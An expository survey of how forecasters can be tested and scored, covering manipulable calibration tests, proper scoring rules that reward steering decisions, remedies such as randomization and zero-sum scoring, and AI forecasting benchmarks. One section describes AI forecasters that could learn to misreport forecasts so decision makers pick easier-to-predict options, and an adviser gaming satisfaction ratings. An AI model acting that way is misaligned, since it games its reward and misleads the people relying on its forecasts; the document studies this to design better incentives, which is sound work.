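Bob's ability to pass depends heavily on the requirement that Alice pass any correct theory. She can't fail everyone who keeps saying 50%, because that forecast is correct if the outcomes are fair coin tosses. Keeping the test secret doesn't necessarily help. If Alice picks at random from several tests that all satisfy her requirement, the mixture satisfies it too, and Bob can prepare for the mixture if he knows the odds of each test being picked.

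Two later papers relax the requirement of a fixed date. In *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) let Alice reject Bob at any time. She can also use his forecasts for branches that events didn't take, provided they concern dates no later than the rejection. Bob can still manipulate the test. So in the insulation example, reading both the 0.8 and the 0.2 would not make a test safe from manipulation. Alice would also need forecasts that depend on data nobody has seen when she reaches her verdict.

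In Shmaya's *Many inspections are manipulable* (2008), Alice can wait until she has seen the entire infinite series, but she sees only the forecasts issued along the way. Every such test is manipulable if it is a Borel function, a technical condition that covers any test an evaluator would plausibly write down. The result holds for forecasts of any finite number of future periods, but it can fail if Alice asks for a forecast of something that no finite record can settle, such as whether it will rain infinitely often.

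### Reading the whole theory

Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg showed in 2006 that a test that can't be manipulated exists if Bob has to hand over his whole theory before any data arrive. Their proof relied on the continuum hypothesis, an assumption about the sizes of infinite sets that can't be proved or refuted from the standard axioms of mathematics. In *A Nonmanipulable Test* (2009), Olszewski and Sandroni explicitly constructed such a test, the global category test, without that assumption.

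Alice starts with a list of infinite histories s¹, s², … chosen so that every finite run of outcomes is the beginning of at least one of them. All the histories with only finitely many 1s will do. For each listed history sⁱ and each whole number k, she finds the first date t at which

P(C(sⁱ, t) − {sⁱ}) ≤ 1/2^(k+i)

where C(sⁱ, t) is the set of all histories that match sⁱ up to date t. In words, she follows sⁱ until Bob's theory gives very little probability to matching it for that long and departing from it later. Call the resulting set C(sⁱ, t) the level-k neighbourhood of sⁱ. Alice rejects the theory if the realized history is not on her list but falls inside some neighbourhood at every level k.

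Suppose Bob's theory is that the outcomes are fair coin tosses, and s¹ is all zeros. The theory gives probability 1/2ᵗ to the set of histories that start with t zeros and depart from s¹ later. The level-k neighbourhood of s¹ is therefore the set of histories that start with k + 1 zeros.

The probability that Alice rejects a correct theory is zero. At level k, the probabilities of the neighbourhoods, excluding the listed histories themselves, add up to at most 1/2^(k+1) + 1/2^(k+2) + … = 1/2ᵏ. Alice rejects only if the history falls inside a neighbourhood at every level, so the probability that she rejects a correct theory is at most 1/2ᵏ for every k.

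Randomizing doesn't help Bob, because every theory he might announce has a neighbourhood around every listed history. Around each listed history, Alice can find a smaller neighbourhood that lies inside those of nearly all the theories his random device might choose. Olszewski and Sandroni combine these smaller neighbourhoods into a set of histories on which Bob is certain to fail. The set is large in a topological sense because the histories outside it form a countable union of sets that are each full of gaps.

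Alice subtracts sⁱ in the formula, so she needs forecasts for histories that don't occur. To find the probability Bob gives to sⁱ itself, she needs his forecasts for every later date along it, including dates after the realized history has departed from it. The test uses those forecasts only to decide which outcomes should count against the theory, and doesn't check whether they are accurate.

### What the test is worth to Alice

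Olszewski and Sandroni explain the value of such a test with a contract. Suppose Alice pays Bob a reward worth 1 for his theory, and he suffers a penalty worth 10 if her test rejects it. The test rejects a correct theory at most 5% of the time, so an expert who knows the truth expects at least 1 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 and accepts. If the test is manipulable, an ignorant Bob can expect almost as much whatever happens, so he accepts too. If Alice uses the global category test, some histories are certain to get his theory rejected, which leaves him with 1 − 10 = −9. An ignorant Bob who judges contracts by their worst case will refuse.

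Olszewski and Sandroni acknowledge that a less pessimistic Bob might accept. They also say they are not claiming that the test is likely to reject an ignorant expert, or that a theory that passes must be close to the truth.

Their *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (2008) shows how serious these limits are. For any probability distribution over histories that Alice names, Bob can randomize so that the histories on which he is likely to fail have almost no total probability under her distribution, even if they form a topologically large set.

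The same paper proves that Bob can delay rejection for any number of periods he chooses in advance. This holds for every test that rarely rejects a correct theory, including the global category test. So an evaluator who plans to stop after 1,000 questions and accepts any theory as possibly true can't rule out manipulation, even with Bob's forecasts for every branch. The theorems show that unrealized forecasts matter in principle, but they are little help to an evaluator with a fixed amount of data.

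### Ruling out some theories

Alice can do better if she assumes something about the world. In one of Olszewski and Sandroni's examples, she excludes theories whose forecasts stay too close to 50%. A theory qualifies only if the average of (forecast − 0.5)² over the first m periods is above some threshold in every history to which the theory assigns positive probability. Bob passes if his theory assigned the realized history at least K times its probability under fair coin flips.

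With K = 20 and m = 200, an expert who correctly forecasts either 70% or 30% each day passes about 99% of the time. If the outcomes are coin tosses, the ratio of Bob's probability to the coin's averages 1, whatever his theory, so it reaches 20 at most 5% of the time. Therefore, however he randomizes, he fails with a probability of at least 95% on at least one history.

This works by a fixed date, and the ratio depends only on forecasts along the realized path. An assumption about the world can therefore replace the unrealized forecasts used in the global category test. But Alice may then reject an expert who correctly forecasts 50% every day.

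Some assumptions aren't enough to stop Bob from manipulating a test. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, consider theories in which the order of outcomes doesn't matter, as with repeated tosses of a coin whose bias is unknown. They show that Bob can still manipulate any prequential test with finite data, but they construct one with infinite data that he can't manipulate.

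Their test works because a tester can learn the coin's bias from the long-run frequency of heads, and can work out everything Bob believed about the bias at the start from his forecasts along a single history. For example, if he gives heads a probability of 1/2 on the first toss and 2/3 after one head, he must have given two heads in a row a probability of 1/3. Further forecasts narrow down what he could have believed. In this setting, the realized forecasts determine all the unrealized ones, but only if the series is endless.

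### Computing power, rivals and research

The manipulability theorems also assume that Bob has unlimited computing power. Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra devised a test in which the outcomes encode a large number followed by its possible factors. The test is quick to run, and it fails any forecaster who doesn't give the correct factors a high probability when they appear. As Foster and Vohra explain in their survey, an ignorant forecaster could be sure of passing only if it could factor such numbers, and commercial cryptography relies on that being hard. This proves that some tests are hard to game, but the test is artificial, and ordinary calibration is easy to fake.

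Alice can also bring in a rival expert. Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed checking each expert's calibration separately for each combination of the experts' forecasts. If one expert says 50% every day and another alternates between 100% and 0%, this check immediately exposes the first. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein compare the probabilities two experts gave to what happened. According to *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019), if one expert knows the true process and the other is ignorant, either their test picks the informed expert or the two experts' forecasts are close. Neither method needs forecasts for unrealized branches.

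Foster and Vohra report that if none of the experts knows the truth, they can all pass a comparative test without coordinating. An ignorant expert who knows a rival's method also knows what test to expect, so the original theorems apply again.

The problem is harder when the experts choose actions and only one action's result is visible. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) uses the example of a government and an opposition. The public sees the results of the government's choices but not what would have followed from the opposition's proposals. Each side cares only about being judged the better informed. If both announce their choices at the same time, the public can identify the better-informed side in the long run by scoring each observation and averaging the scores. If one side announces first and the other responds, no such scoring method works in general.

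Even the successful method distorts the government's decisions. With two options, any scoring method that identifies the better-informed side leads the government to choose actions that make it look good, so it achieves at most half the possible benefit, which is no more than choosing at random would guarantee.

The most recent approach, in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026), redefines an expert as someone who starts with no better information than a charlatan but can pay to find out more. The tester pays the forecaster a fee. The forecaster then names the outcome he thinks least likely and pays a penalty if it happens.

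Suppose one of two possible outcomes has a 75% chance, but nobody knows which. A pilot study identifies the more likely outcome with 75% accuracy. A charlatan who thinks the two outcomes equally likely and does no research pays the penalty half the time. An expert who runs the study and names the outcome it suggests is less likely pays the penalty 3/8 of the time. If the fee is 45, the penalty 100 and the cost of the study 5, the charlatan expects 45 − 50 = −5 and refuses, while the expert expects 45 − 37.5 − 5 = 2.5 and accepts.

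The fee is also high enough for experts with other starting beliefs to accept. But a charlatan who is confident about which outcome is more likely will accept it too. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract can deter every charlatan without also deterring experts. Without the opportunity to learn, every charlatan would accept any contract that every expert would accept.

### Ranking forecasters instead of passing them

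The manipulability theorems are about pass-or-fail tests run by someone with no prior beliefs about how the world works. They don't show that an ignorant forecaster can match an informed one on a proper score. If it rains every second day, a forecaster who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 however long the contest runs, while one who knows the pattern gets a perfect score of 0.

Foster and Vohra point out that proper scores are good for comparing forecasters but can't validate a single forecaster when the process behind the events is unknown. A Brier score of 0.25 is the best anyone could expect if each day has an independent 50% chance of rain, but it is very poor if it always rains every second day. Alice would have to know how predictable the weather is to set a pass mark, and that is part of what she wanted to learn from an expert.

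Foster and Hart conclude that evaluators should test expertise with the Brier score and not with calibration alone. They also give a simple way to improve a forecaster's score, which is to replace each forecast with the frequency of rain on the earlier days that had the same forecast. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the original calibration score, whatever the weather. It brings the score of the forecaster who says 75% and 25% down from 0.0625 towards 0. The score of the one who always says 50% stays at about 0.25, because the procedure can't separate wet days from dry days that had the same forecast.

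## When the forecast decides which branch happens

Void questions keep forecasters honest only if the forecast can't affect the condition. It often can, because people tend to ask for conditional forecasts when they are about to choose between the conditions. If they act on the answers, a proper scoring rule can reward a forecaster for lying about which option is best.

The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm published the standard example in 2010, and Boeken and colleagues adapted it to the Brier score. Suppose a funder can pay for either a clinic, which has a 0.5 chance of succeeding, or a school, which has a 0.25 chance. The funder asks a forecaster for both probabilities and backs the project with the higher forecast. The forecaster knows the true chances and wants the best score.

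An honest forecaster reports 0.5 for the clinic and 0.25 for the school. The funder picks the clinic, and the expected Brier score is 0.5 × 0.5² + 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.25. A dishonest forecaster reports 0.2 for the clinic and 0.25 for the school. The funder picks the school, and the expected score is 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25², or about 0.19. Lower scores are better, so the forecaster does better in expectation by lying. (Boeken and colleagues reverse the sign, giving −0.25 and −0.19.) The funder ends up with half the chance of success that the clinic offered, and nobody tests the 0.2 forecast because the clinic never opens.

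### Why the lie pays

When a forecast can't influence events, the noise in the expected Brier score, p(1 − p), is the same whatever the forecaster reports. Here the report determines which project the funder backs, and so whether the noise is 0.25 or 0.19. The forecaster makes no error about the school and isn't penalized for the error about the clinic.

The forecaster can get a better score by understating the better project's chances. Exaggerating the school's chances wouldn't work as well, because the forecaster would have to put them above 0.5 to get the school funded, and the evaluator would then score that exaggerated forecast, for an expected penalty of more than 0.25.

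Proper scores favour options whose results are close to certain, whether good or bad. If the clinic had a 0.9 chance of success and the school 0.6, the noise would be 0.09 for the clinic and 0.24 for the school, and an honest forecast would get the better expected score. If the clinic had a 0.6 chance and the school 0.05, the forecaster could expect a much better score by steering the funder towards the school, which would almost certainly fail.

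*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives a medical example. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. No forecast can be right, because any forecast above 70% triggers the care and lowers the risk to 20%, while any other forecast leaves the risk at 90%. The best (lowest) expected Brier score is 0.13, for a forecast of exactly 70%, which is just too low to trigger the care. Any higher forecast scores more than 0.41.

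Asking for two conditional forecasts means there is again a correct answer, 90% without the care and 20% with it. But the noise is lower without the care (0.09) than with it (0.16), so the forecaster scores best by reporting 90% without the care and an even higher number with it. The unit then withholds the care, and the forecaster's record looks excellent.

Conditional forecasts restore a right answer only if the condition covers every way the forecast could affect the outcome. Boeken and colleagues prove that this requirement can't be relaxed without further assumptions. The requirement is easy to violate, as Hudson shows with a professor who asks for a forecast for each nearby restaurant but not for each dish. A forecaster can still influence what the professor orders by predicting that the professor won't enjoy the meal, which might lead the professor to choose something cheap.

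Acting on forecasts can also change the correct forecast. If legislators voted on the insulation bill based only on forecasts, its passage would no longer be a sign of high energy prices, and the correct forecast of B after passage would fall from 0.30 to 0.21.

### How an AI model might learn to steer

Most AI forecasters train on past questions, where no forecast can change the result. Hudson lists several ways these forecasters could still steer decisions. A model might search for the forecast with the best expected score, or it might learn to pursue accuracy on historical data and keep doing so when its forecasts have influence.

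Selection between models could have the same effect even if neither model acts strategically. Suppose a developer has two models advising different funders, each with the same choice between a clinic and a school. One model correctly puts the clinic at 0.5, while the other mistakenly puts it at 0.2. The mistaken model's funders always choose schools, so its score averages about 0.19, while the accurate model's averages 0.25. A developer who keeps the model with the better record will keep the mistaken one.

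Traders in a market face a different temptation. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind energy. Traders earn money by improving on the previous forecast. The current forecast is a 2/3 chance that solar would make a profit and a 2/5 chance that wind would. The last trader agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is only 1/3.

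If this trader only corrects the solar forecast, the company chooses wind, the solar market becomes void, and the trader earns nothing. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the trader expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast. The trader has steered the company towards the option whose market forecast was most wrong, which needn't be the easiest one to predict.

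### What no scoring rule can do

Othman and Sandholm proved that the problem extends beyond the Brier score to every symmetric scoring rule, if the decision maker always takes the option with the best forecast. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, regardless of which ones the decision maker wants. As Hudson explains, no such rule can ensure in this setting that the forecaster reveals the best option and reports its chances truthfully.

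Chen and colleagues prove that, even with asymmetric rules, a decision market can strictly reward the truth about every option only if every option has some chance of being chosen. Otherwise, as with the failed insulation bill, no scoring rule can give a better score to the trader who is right about the untried option. There are exceptions for a single forecaster, but a tiny change in the forecast can remove them.

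Boeken and colleagues (2025) extend the limit to any decision maker who picks the option with the highest expected utility according to the forecast. A proper scoring rule can then use the forecasts for untaken options only to work out which option the decision maker will take, so it can't reward those forecasts for accuracy.

They also prove a broader result for cases where the evaluator doesn't know how forecasts affect decisions. In these cases, ordinary proper scores may not ensure honesty even about the option that gets tested. Suppose a funder backs a risky project only if its forecast chance of success is at least 20%, and otherwise backs another with a 50% chance. The risky project's true chance is 10%. An honest forecaster sends the money to the other project and expects a score of 0.25. A forecaster who exaggerates the risky project's chance to 20% expects 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. The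 exaggeration adds only 0.01 to the expected score, while getting an easier question lowers it by 0.16.

The same theorem covers decision makers who choose partly at random, so randomizing isn't enough unless the evaluator also adjusts the scores.

### Choosing at random

The adjustment that Chen and colleagues propose is to divide the score by the probability of the option taken. Let φₐ be the probability that the decision maker takes option a, and Sₐ the score for the forecast about it. Then

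Expected score = Σ φₐ × E[Sₐ] / φₐ = Σ E[Sₐ]

The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster expects the same total score as if the decision maker had tried every option and graded every forecast. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who can mark only one question on each exam. Students have no reason to neglect any question if each one might be marked and the assistant gives more weight to those that were less likely to be picked.

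Suppose the funder backs the project with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other 5%. An honest forecaster expects a total score of 0.25 + 0.19 = 0.44. Forecasting 0.2 for the clinic makes the expected total worse by (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.09, even though the funder then backs the clinic only 5% of the time.

But the scores become very uneven, because dividing by 0.05 multiplies a score by 20. The honest forecaster gets about 0.26 whenever the funder picks the clinic. When the funder picks the school, the forecaster gets 1.25 if it fails and 11.25 if it succeeds. A scheme that would normally pay up to £100 must pay up to £2,000 when the funder picks an option that had a 5% chance of being chosen, and up to £10,000 when the chance was 1%. Hudson adds that training an AI model with very small probabilities requires very large amounts of data.

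The other drawback is that the decision maker must sometimes take an option that looks worse. For the funder, a 5% chance of backing the school lowers the overall chance of success from 0.5 to 0.4875. The intensive care unit would have to withhold care from one patient in 20, raising that patient's risk of death from 20% to 90%. Few hospitals would do this, and forecasters have no reason to be honest if they don't believe the decision maker will follow through. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also point out that the decision maker needn't fix the odds in advance, as long as forecasters expect every option to have some chance of being chosen.

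Boeken and colleagues also point out that the evaluator has to know the probability of each option being chosen or estimate it without bias, and that it isn't clear an unbiased estimate of the adjustment exists. A funder who chooses by rolling dice knows these probabilities, but they would have to be estimated for a committee that sometimes ignores its advisers.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) avoids randomizing by asking for forecasts of something the evaluator can observe for every option. For instance, if the funder ran small pilots of both projects, the forecaster could predict the pilots' results, and the evaluator could grade both predictions whatever the funder decided. The method works only as well as the pilots predict the full projects.

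### Paying for results

A decision maker who mainly wants good advice can instead give the forecaster a stake in the result. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert who recommends an option and predicts how well it will turn out. They show that the payments that keep the expert honest work like selling the expert shares in the project.

Suppose the funder offers shares that each pay £1 if the chosen project succeeds. The price starts at zero and rises steadily with the amount bought, reaching £1 when the expert owns a whole share. An expert who recommends the clinic values a share at 50p, so they stop buying at half a share. That half costs 12.5p and should return 25p, for an expected profit of 12.5p. Recommending the school would bring an expected profit of about 3p. The expert therefore recommends the clinic, and the funder can infer the forecast of 0.5 from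 how much the expert buys.

For a project that either succeeds or fails, the expert's profit is half of (y − Brier score), where y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The expert is therefore paid for accuracy plus a bonus for success, and the bonus outweighs the incentive to choose a question that is easier to forecast. This doesn't contradict Othman and Sandholm's theorem because the rule isn't symmetric. It rewards one outcome over the other, so its designer has to know which outcome the funder wants.

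With more than two outcomes, the decision maker learns less. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that payments can strictly reward honesty only about which option is best and its expected value to the decision maker. The payments can't also reward honesty about how risky that option is or how likely a particular outcome is. Suppose the best option leads to one of four equally likely outcomes, and another option is certain to lead to a bad outcome. Under a quadratic score where higher is better, an accurate forecast earns an expected 0.25 for the best option and 1 for the bad one. Paying the expert by this score would encourage the expert to recommend the bad option.

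A stake in the result also requires a measure of how good the result is. A company can use its profits as the measure, but Hudson argues that people often can't specify what they value, and that some outcomes could change their values or their ability to report them. For example, an AI adviser rewarded according to users' satisfaction ratings would benefit from anything that raised those ratings.

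Oesterheld and Conitzer show that consulting several experts adds another restriction: in general, none of them can be allowed to profit if the project fails. This rules out the short-selling that corrects high prices in ordinary markets. The decision maker also cannot pay experts according to how much their evidence changed the decision, and may have to pay an expert whose information turns out to be useless as much as one whose information was decisive.

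### Taking away the reward for easy questions

Boeken and colleagues suggest combining a stake in the result with a small payment for accuracy:

Score = U + Δ × S′

U is the value of the result, S′ is a strictly proper score, and both lie between 0 and 1. Δ is smaller than the gap in expected value between any two options, so the forecaster can't gain more from an easier question than it would lose from a worse result. The gap between the clinic and the school is 0.25, so the funder could set Δ to 0.2 and use 1 minus the Brier score as S′. An honest forecaster then expects 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65, and one that steers the funder to the school expects about 0.41.

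This method can elicit the full set of probabilities for the option taken, which shares alone can't do. But the decision maker must know in advance that the options aren't too similar. If they might differ by only 0.01, the bonus for accuracy has to be smaller than that, so the forecaster has little reason to get the details right.

Their other proposal is to subtract an estimate of the noise, so that the forecaster pays only for the error. A single success or failure gives no information about how noisy an option is, but two or more do. Suppose the funder opens n clinics and a share p̂ of them succeed. The estimate of the forecaster's squared error is

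(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1)

With two clinics and an honest forecast of 0.5, exactly one clinic succeeds half the time, and the formula gives −0.25. Otherwise both succeed or both fail, and it gives 0.25. The average is 0, which is the true error. An honest forecaster expects 0 for any option, however unpredictable, and so gains nothing by steering which option is chosen.

But a forecaster who gives the clinic a probability of 0.2 and sends the funder to the school also has an expected score of 0. The method removes the reward for this lie without penalizing it, so the funder has to rely on the forecaster to be honest with no incentive to be. It also needs at least two results for each option it grades, which a hospital can get by treating hundreds of similar patients but a legislature can't get from a single vote on an insulation bill.

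### Setting forecasters against each other

Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and give each one its own proper score for the option taken minus the others' average score for that option. If the decision maker takes an option that is easier to predict, everyone's raw score improves, but the relative scores stay the same.

In one version, the decision maker believes the most favourable forecast for each option and picks the option whose forecast is highest. Suppose two forecasters both know the true chances for the clinic and the school. If both understate the clinic's chance as 0.2, the funder picks the school and each gets a relative score of 0. If one of them instead reported the true 0.5, the funder would pick the clinic, and that forecaster would expect to win by 0.09. If one forecaster exaggerates the school's chance to 0.6, the funder picks the school, and an honest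 rival expects to win by (0.6 − 0.25)², or about 0.12. Neither case is an equilibrium, because a forecaster who lied would gain by changing their report.

The decision maker can therefore always take the best option without randomizing or specifying a utility function. Hudson also proves that every symmetric method that achieves this is zero-sum, meaning that the forecasters' relative scores add up to a constant, so developers are unlikely to create the right incentives by accident.

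Forecasts for untaken options are still mostly unconstrained. Suppose a forecaster gives the school a probability of 0 when the true probability is 0.25. Under the Brier score, a rival has no incentive to expose the mistake, because the rival would have to get the school funded by forecasting above 0.5, which is a slightly larger error. Under the log score, the rival would benefit from doing so, because a forecast of 0 for something possible has an expected score of minus infinity. Hudson also shows that a decision maker who randomizes among a few acceptable options can strictly reward honesty about all of them. Unlike the method of Chen and colleagues, this never requires taking an option that the decision maker considers catastrophic.

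The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. If one of them honestly but mistakenly gives solar energy a 2/3 chance of success, a company that believes the most favourable forecast will choose solar over wind, even if a rival correctly gives it 1/3. The better-informed forecaster profits from the company's mistake and has no reason to prevent it.

The 2024 version of *Joint Scoring Rules* describes experiments in a small simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes. Hudson trained models to predict the outcomes, and the training accounted for how each forecast would affect the decision. With ordinary scoring, the models became most accurate about the chosen actions, but their accuracy across all the actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The decision maker's results stopped improving at about the same time. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy and results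 both kept improving. The method also worked when the two forecasts came from slightly different versions of one model, which is some evidence that it can tolerate small differences in information. It hasn't been shown to work with real decisions.

### What each remedy tests

*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), which designs payments for written advice, treats random choice, proxies and zero-sum scores as "interchangeable modules". All three reduce the incentive to steer, but they provide different information about untaken options. The next table shows how much a forecaster expects to gain or lose from each of two lies in the clinic and school example. The first lie changes the funder's choice, and the second doesn't. The amounts in different rows are on different scales, so only their signs are comparable.

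| Scoring method | Calling the clinic 0.2 instead of 0.5 | Calling the school 0.05 instead of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score for the option taken | gains 0.06 | 0 |
| Random choice (95% and 5%), score divided by probability | loses 0.09 | loses 0.04 |
| Shares in the result | loses 0.09 | 0 |
| Result plus accuracy bonus (Δ = 0.2) | loses 0.24 | 0 |
| Brier score with the noise removed | 0 | 0 |
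| Zero-sum score against an honest rival | loses 0.09 | 0 |

The zeros in the last column may not matter to a funder who only wants to choose well, because the funder picks the clinic whether the school's chance is 0.25 or 0.05. They do matter if the funder wants to know how much better the clinic is, or might need the school's figure later if the clinic falls through. Only random choice penalizes both lies, because the funder then sometimes builds the school.

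### Honest mistakes that last

A lack of evidence about untaken options can also mislead people who have no reason to lie. Suppose the funder has no adviser and believes that clinics have a 0.2 chance of success and schools 0.25. The funder builds only schools, and about a quarter of them succeed, as expected. Even after a thousand schools, the funder has no results from clinics that could correct the mistaken belief about them.

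Game theorists call this situation a self-confirming equilibrium. In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, Fudenberg and Levine (1993) define it as one in which each player does what is best given their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens along the path of play, though they can be wrong about what would happen elsewhere. For example, a firm may stay out of a market because it expects the established seller to start a price war. If the seller would in fact have tolerated a competitor, the firm won't find out as long as it stays out.

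The definition allows any belief that fits what the players have seen. Fudenberg and Kamada (2015) point out that it therefore leaves out players who predict what their opponents would do from what they know about those opponents' interests. If a firm knew that the seller would lose more from a price war than from sharing the market, it would have reason to doubt the threat without testing it.

The alternative is to experiment. In *Steady State Learning and Nash Equilibrium* (1993), Fudenberg and Levine study players who learn from their own matches but never see what their opponents would have done in other situations. If the players live long enough and are very patient, their actions come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which each player does what is best given what the others would actually do.

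Patience matters because the losses from an experiment come at once and the benefits come later. The funder believes a clinic has a 0.2 chance of success and a school has 0.25, so it would expect four successes from 20 clinics instead of five from 20 schools. If a clinic's true chance is 0.5, about ten of the 20 will succeed. Ten or more successes would happen only about 0.3% of the time if the chance were 0.2, so the funder would soon notice its mistake. Each later clinic would then have a chance of success 0.25 higher than a school's. A funder has good reason to try this if it has some doubt about the 0.2 and hundreds of grants still to make. If it has only one grant left, it will build another school.

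## What benchmarks and training for AI forecasters grade today

Void questions give forecasters a reason to be honest about any branch that might occur, but only if someone asks those questions. Judging by their published descriptions, the main tests of AI forecasters on real events don't currently include conditional questions. Forecasters instead estimate the overall chance of an event, and their answers are graded against what happened.

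### The main benchmarks

The first version of *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) came closest to asking conditional questions. It released 1,000 questions for language models every two weeks. Half were combination questions, which paired two events and asked for the probability of both, of only the first, of only the second, and of neither. These four probabilities determine a full conditional forecast. For the insulation bill, the model would report 0.08, 0.02, 0.18 and 0.72, and dividing 0.08 by 0.08 + 0.02 gives its conditional forecast of 0.8.

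A combination question is never void, because one of the four combinations always comes true. But adding up the Brier scores for all four gives the quadratic rule discussed earlier, which, if the bill fails, rewards hedging about what would have happened had it passed. The paired events could also be unrelated, as in the paper's example of a stock market record and Spain winning the World Cup.

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) describes a later design with 500 yes-or-no questions a round. Half are made by applying templates to public data, such as whether riots in the Philippines will exceed their recent average. The other half come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. The description doesn't mention combination questions, and without them a model's answers don't show how it connects two events. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee,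 Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses a simulated world partly because real-world benchmarks can't ordinarily grade forecasts about interventions that nobody made.

FutureSearch's Bench to the Future series uses pastcasting, in which a model forecasts events that have already happened but can search only web pages saved beforehand. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz et al., 2026) presents the second edition, which has 1,417 questions from October 2025. One question was whether Nigeria's university staff union would call a national strike of at least a week by the end of the year. An agent using Claude Opus 4.6 gave this a 72% chance, and FutureSearch's best system gave it 30%. The union reached an agreement with the government instead, so the forecasts got Brier scores of about 0.52 and 0.09. Later news could not have settled a question about whether a strike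 would win a bigger pay rise.

The third edition of FutureSearch's benchmark has 1,907 yes-or-no and numeric questions. According to the company's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026), pastcasting lets developers test a change to their system within hours instead of waiting months for results. FutureSearch plans to add more conditional questions in later editions, but pastcasting can't produce outcomes for questions whose conditions were never met.

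Prophet Arena takes its questions from Kalshi, a prediction market. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) divide each event into yes-or-no markets, such as one for each team that might win the basketball championship. Their results cover 1,367 events, about three-quarters of them in sports. Models forecast each event at several scheduled times before it resolves and receive fresh news each time, much as in Dawid's prequential approach.

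Metaculus runs conditional pairs for human forecasters but leaves them out of its tournaments for AI systems. The summer tournament allows only binary, numeric, discrete and multiple-choice questions (Metaculus, 2026). Including conditional pairs would mean annulling some questions, which the organisers already do. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, they annulled 30 questions in the spring and scored the other 297.

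### What a high score measures

AI systems now do very well on these tests. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The comparison relies on extrapolation, because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. Metaculus's spring tournament found no statistically significant difference between a team of leading bots and a team of professional forecasters on 99 shared questions.

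A system can score well on overall probabilities without estimating probabilities for the branches. ForecastBench shows some models the current market price, and Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 largely copied it. Its forecasts correlated with the prices at 0.994 and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

*The Copier Line*, an analysis of the benchmark's market questions, calculates that a forecaster who always copied the market price would score 70.93 on a scale that Epoch AI describes as running from 0 to 100, with 50 for an uninformed guess. Superforecasters score 4.67 points more than the copier. Of 527 forecasters, 442 score lower than the copier, and none demonstrably beats it after correction for the number of comparisons. In the insulation example, a system that copied a correct market price of 21% for lower energy use would forecast that question perfectly without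 assessing the bill.

ForecastBench's original design also graded some forecasts before their outcomes were known. Until a market question resolved, Karger and colleagues scored a model's forecast by its squared distance from the latest crowd forecast. They justified this by noting that crowd forecasts tend to approach the truth as the resolution date nears. An evaluator could compare a conditional forecast with a crowd's conditional forecast in the same way, but the justification no longer holds once the condition fails, because no further evidence will move the crowd towards the truth about what would have happened had it been met.

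Besides the Brier score and calibration, Prophet Arena measures how much money a model would make by betting at market prices. GPT-5 had a slightly better Brier score than the market, at 0.184 against 0.187, but got back only 94 cents for each dollar it bet. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, 2026) describes a different betting method that made an 80% return in a month of live trading. Profit therefore depends on the betting method as well as the forecasts, and the bets still pay out only on what happened.

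### Training on resolved outcomes

Developers also use resolved questions to train forecasters. In a method called Future-as-Label, they choose a cutoff date and write a question about an event that will be decided after that date. The model reads news from before the cutoff, reasons about the question and gives a probability. A separate system, which doesn't see the forecast, reads later news and records whether the event happened. A scoring rule then turns the forecast and the outcome into a reward.

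Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, used this method to train copies of GPT-OSS-120B, a model with downloadable weights, on 7,076 questions. One question asked whether the Trump administration would announce an end to its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before March 2026. The model received news only up to 15 January.

For each question, the model produces eight answers, and training compares them with each other. If Sᵢ is the reward for answer i, its advantage is

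Aᵢ = Sᵢ − average reward for all the answers to that question

Training makes the reasoning behind an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a model answers four times whether energy use will fall, and it doesn't fall. The reward is minus the Brier score, so a higher reward is better.

| Forecast | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.01 | +0.115 |
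| 0.2 | −0.04 | +0.085 |
| 0.3 | −0.09 | +0.035 |
| 0.6 | −0.36 | −0.235 |

The forecast of 0.1 gets the largest boost even if the right probability was 0.2. These chance errors tend to average out over many questions because the reward is a proper scoring rule.

Training worked with all five scoring rules that Turtel and colleagues tried. On 965 questions kept back for testing, the Brier score fell from 0.186 to 0.165 with either the Brier or the log reward. The average gap between forecasts and observed frequencies fell from 0.110 to 0.057 with the Brier reward and to 0.043 with the log reward. A rule that gives most weight to forecasts near 50% did less well, reaching a Brier score of 0.173 and a gap of 0.095. All five rules reward honesty in theory, so the differences come from how models learn from a limited number of examples. The main comparison used one training run per rule, so small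 differences may be due to chance.

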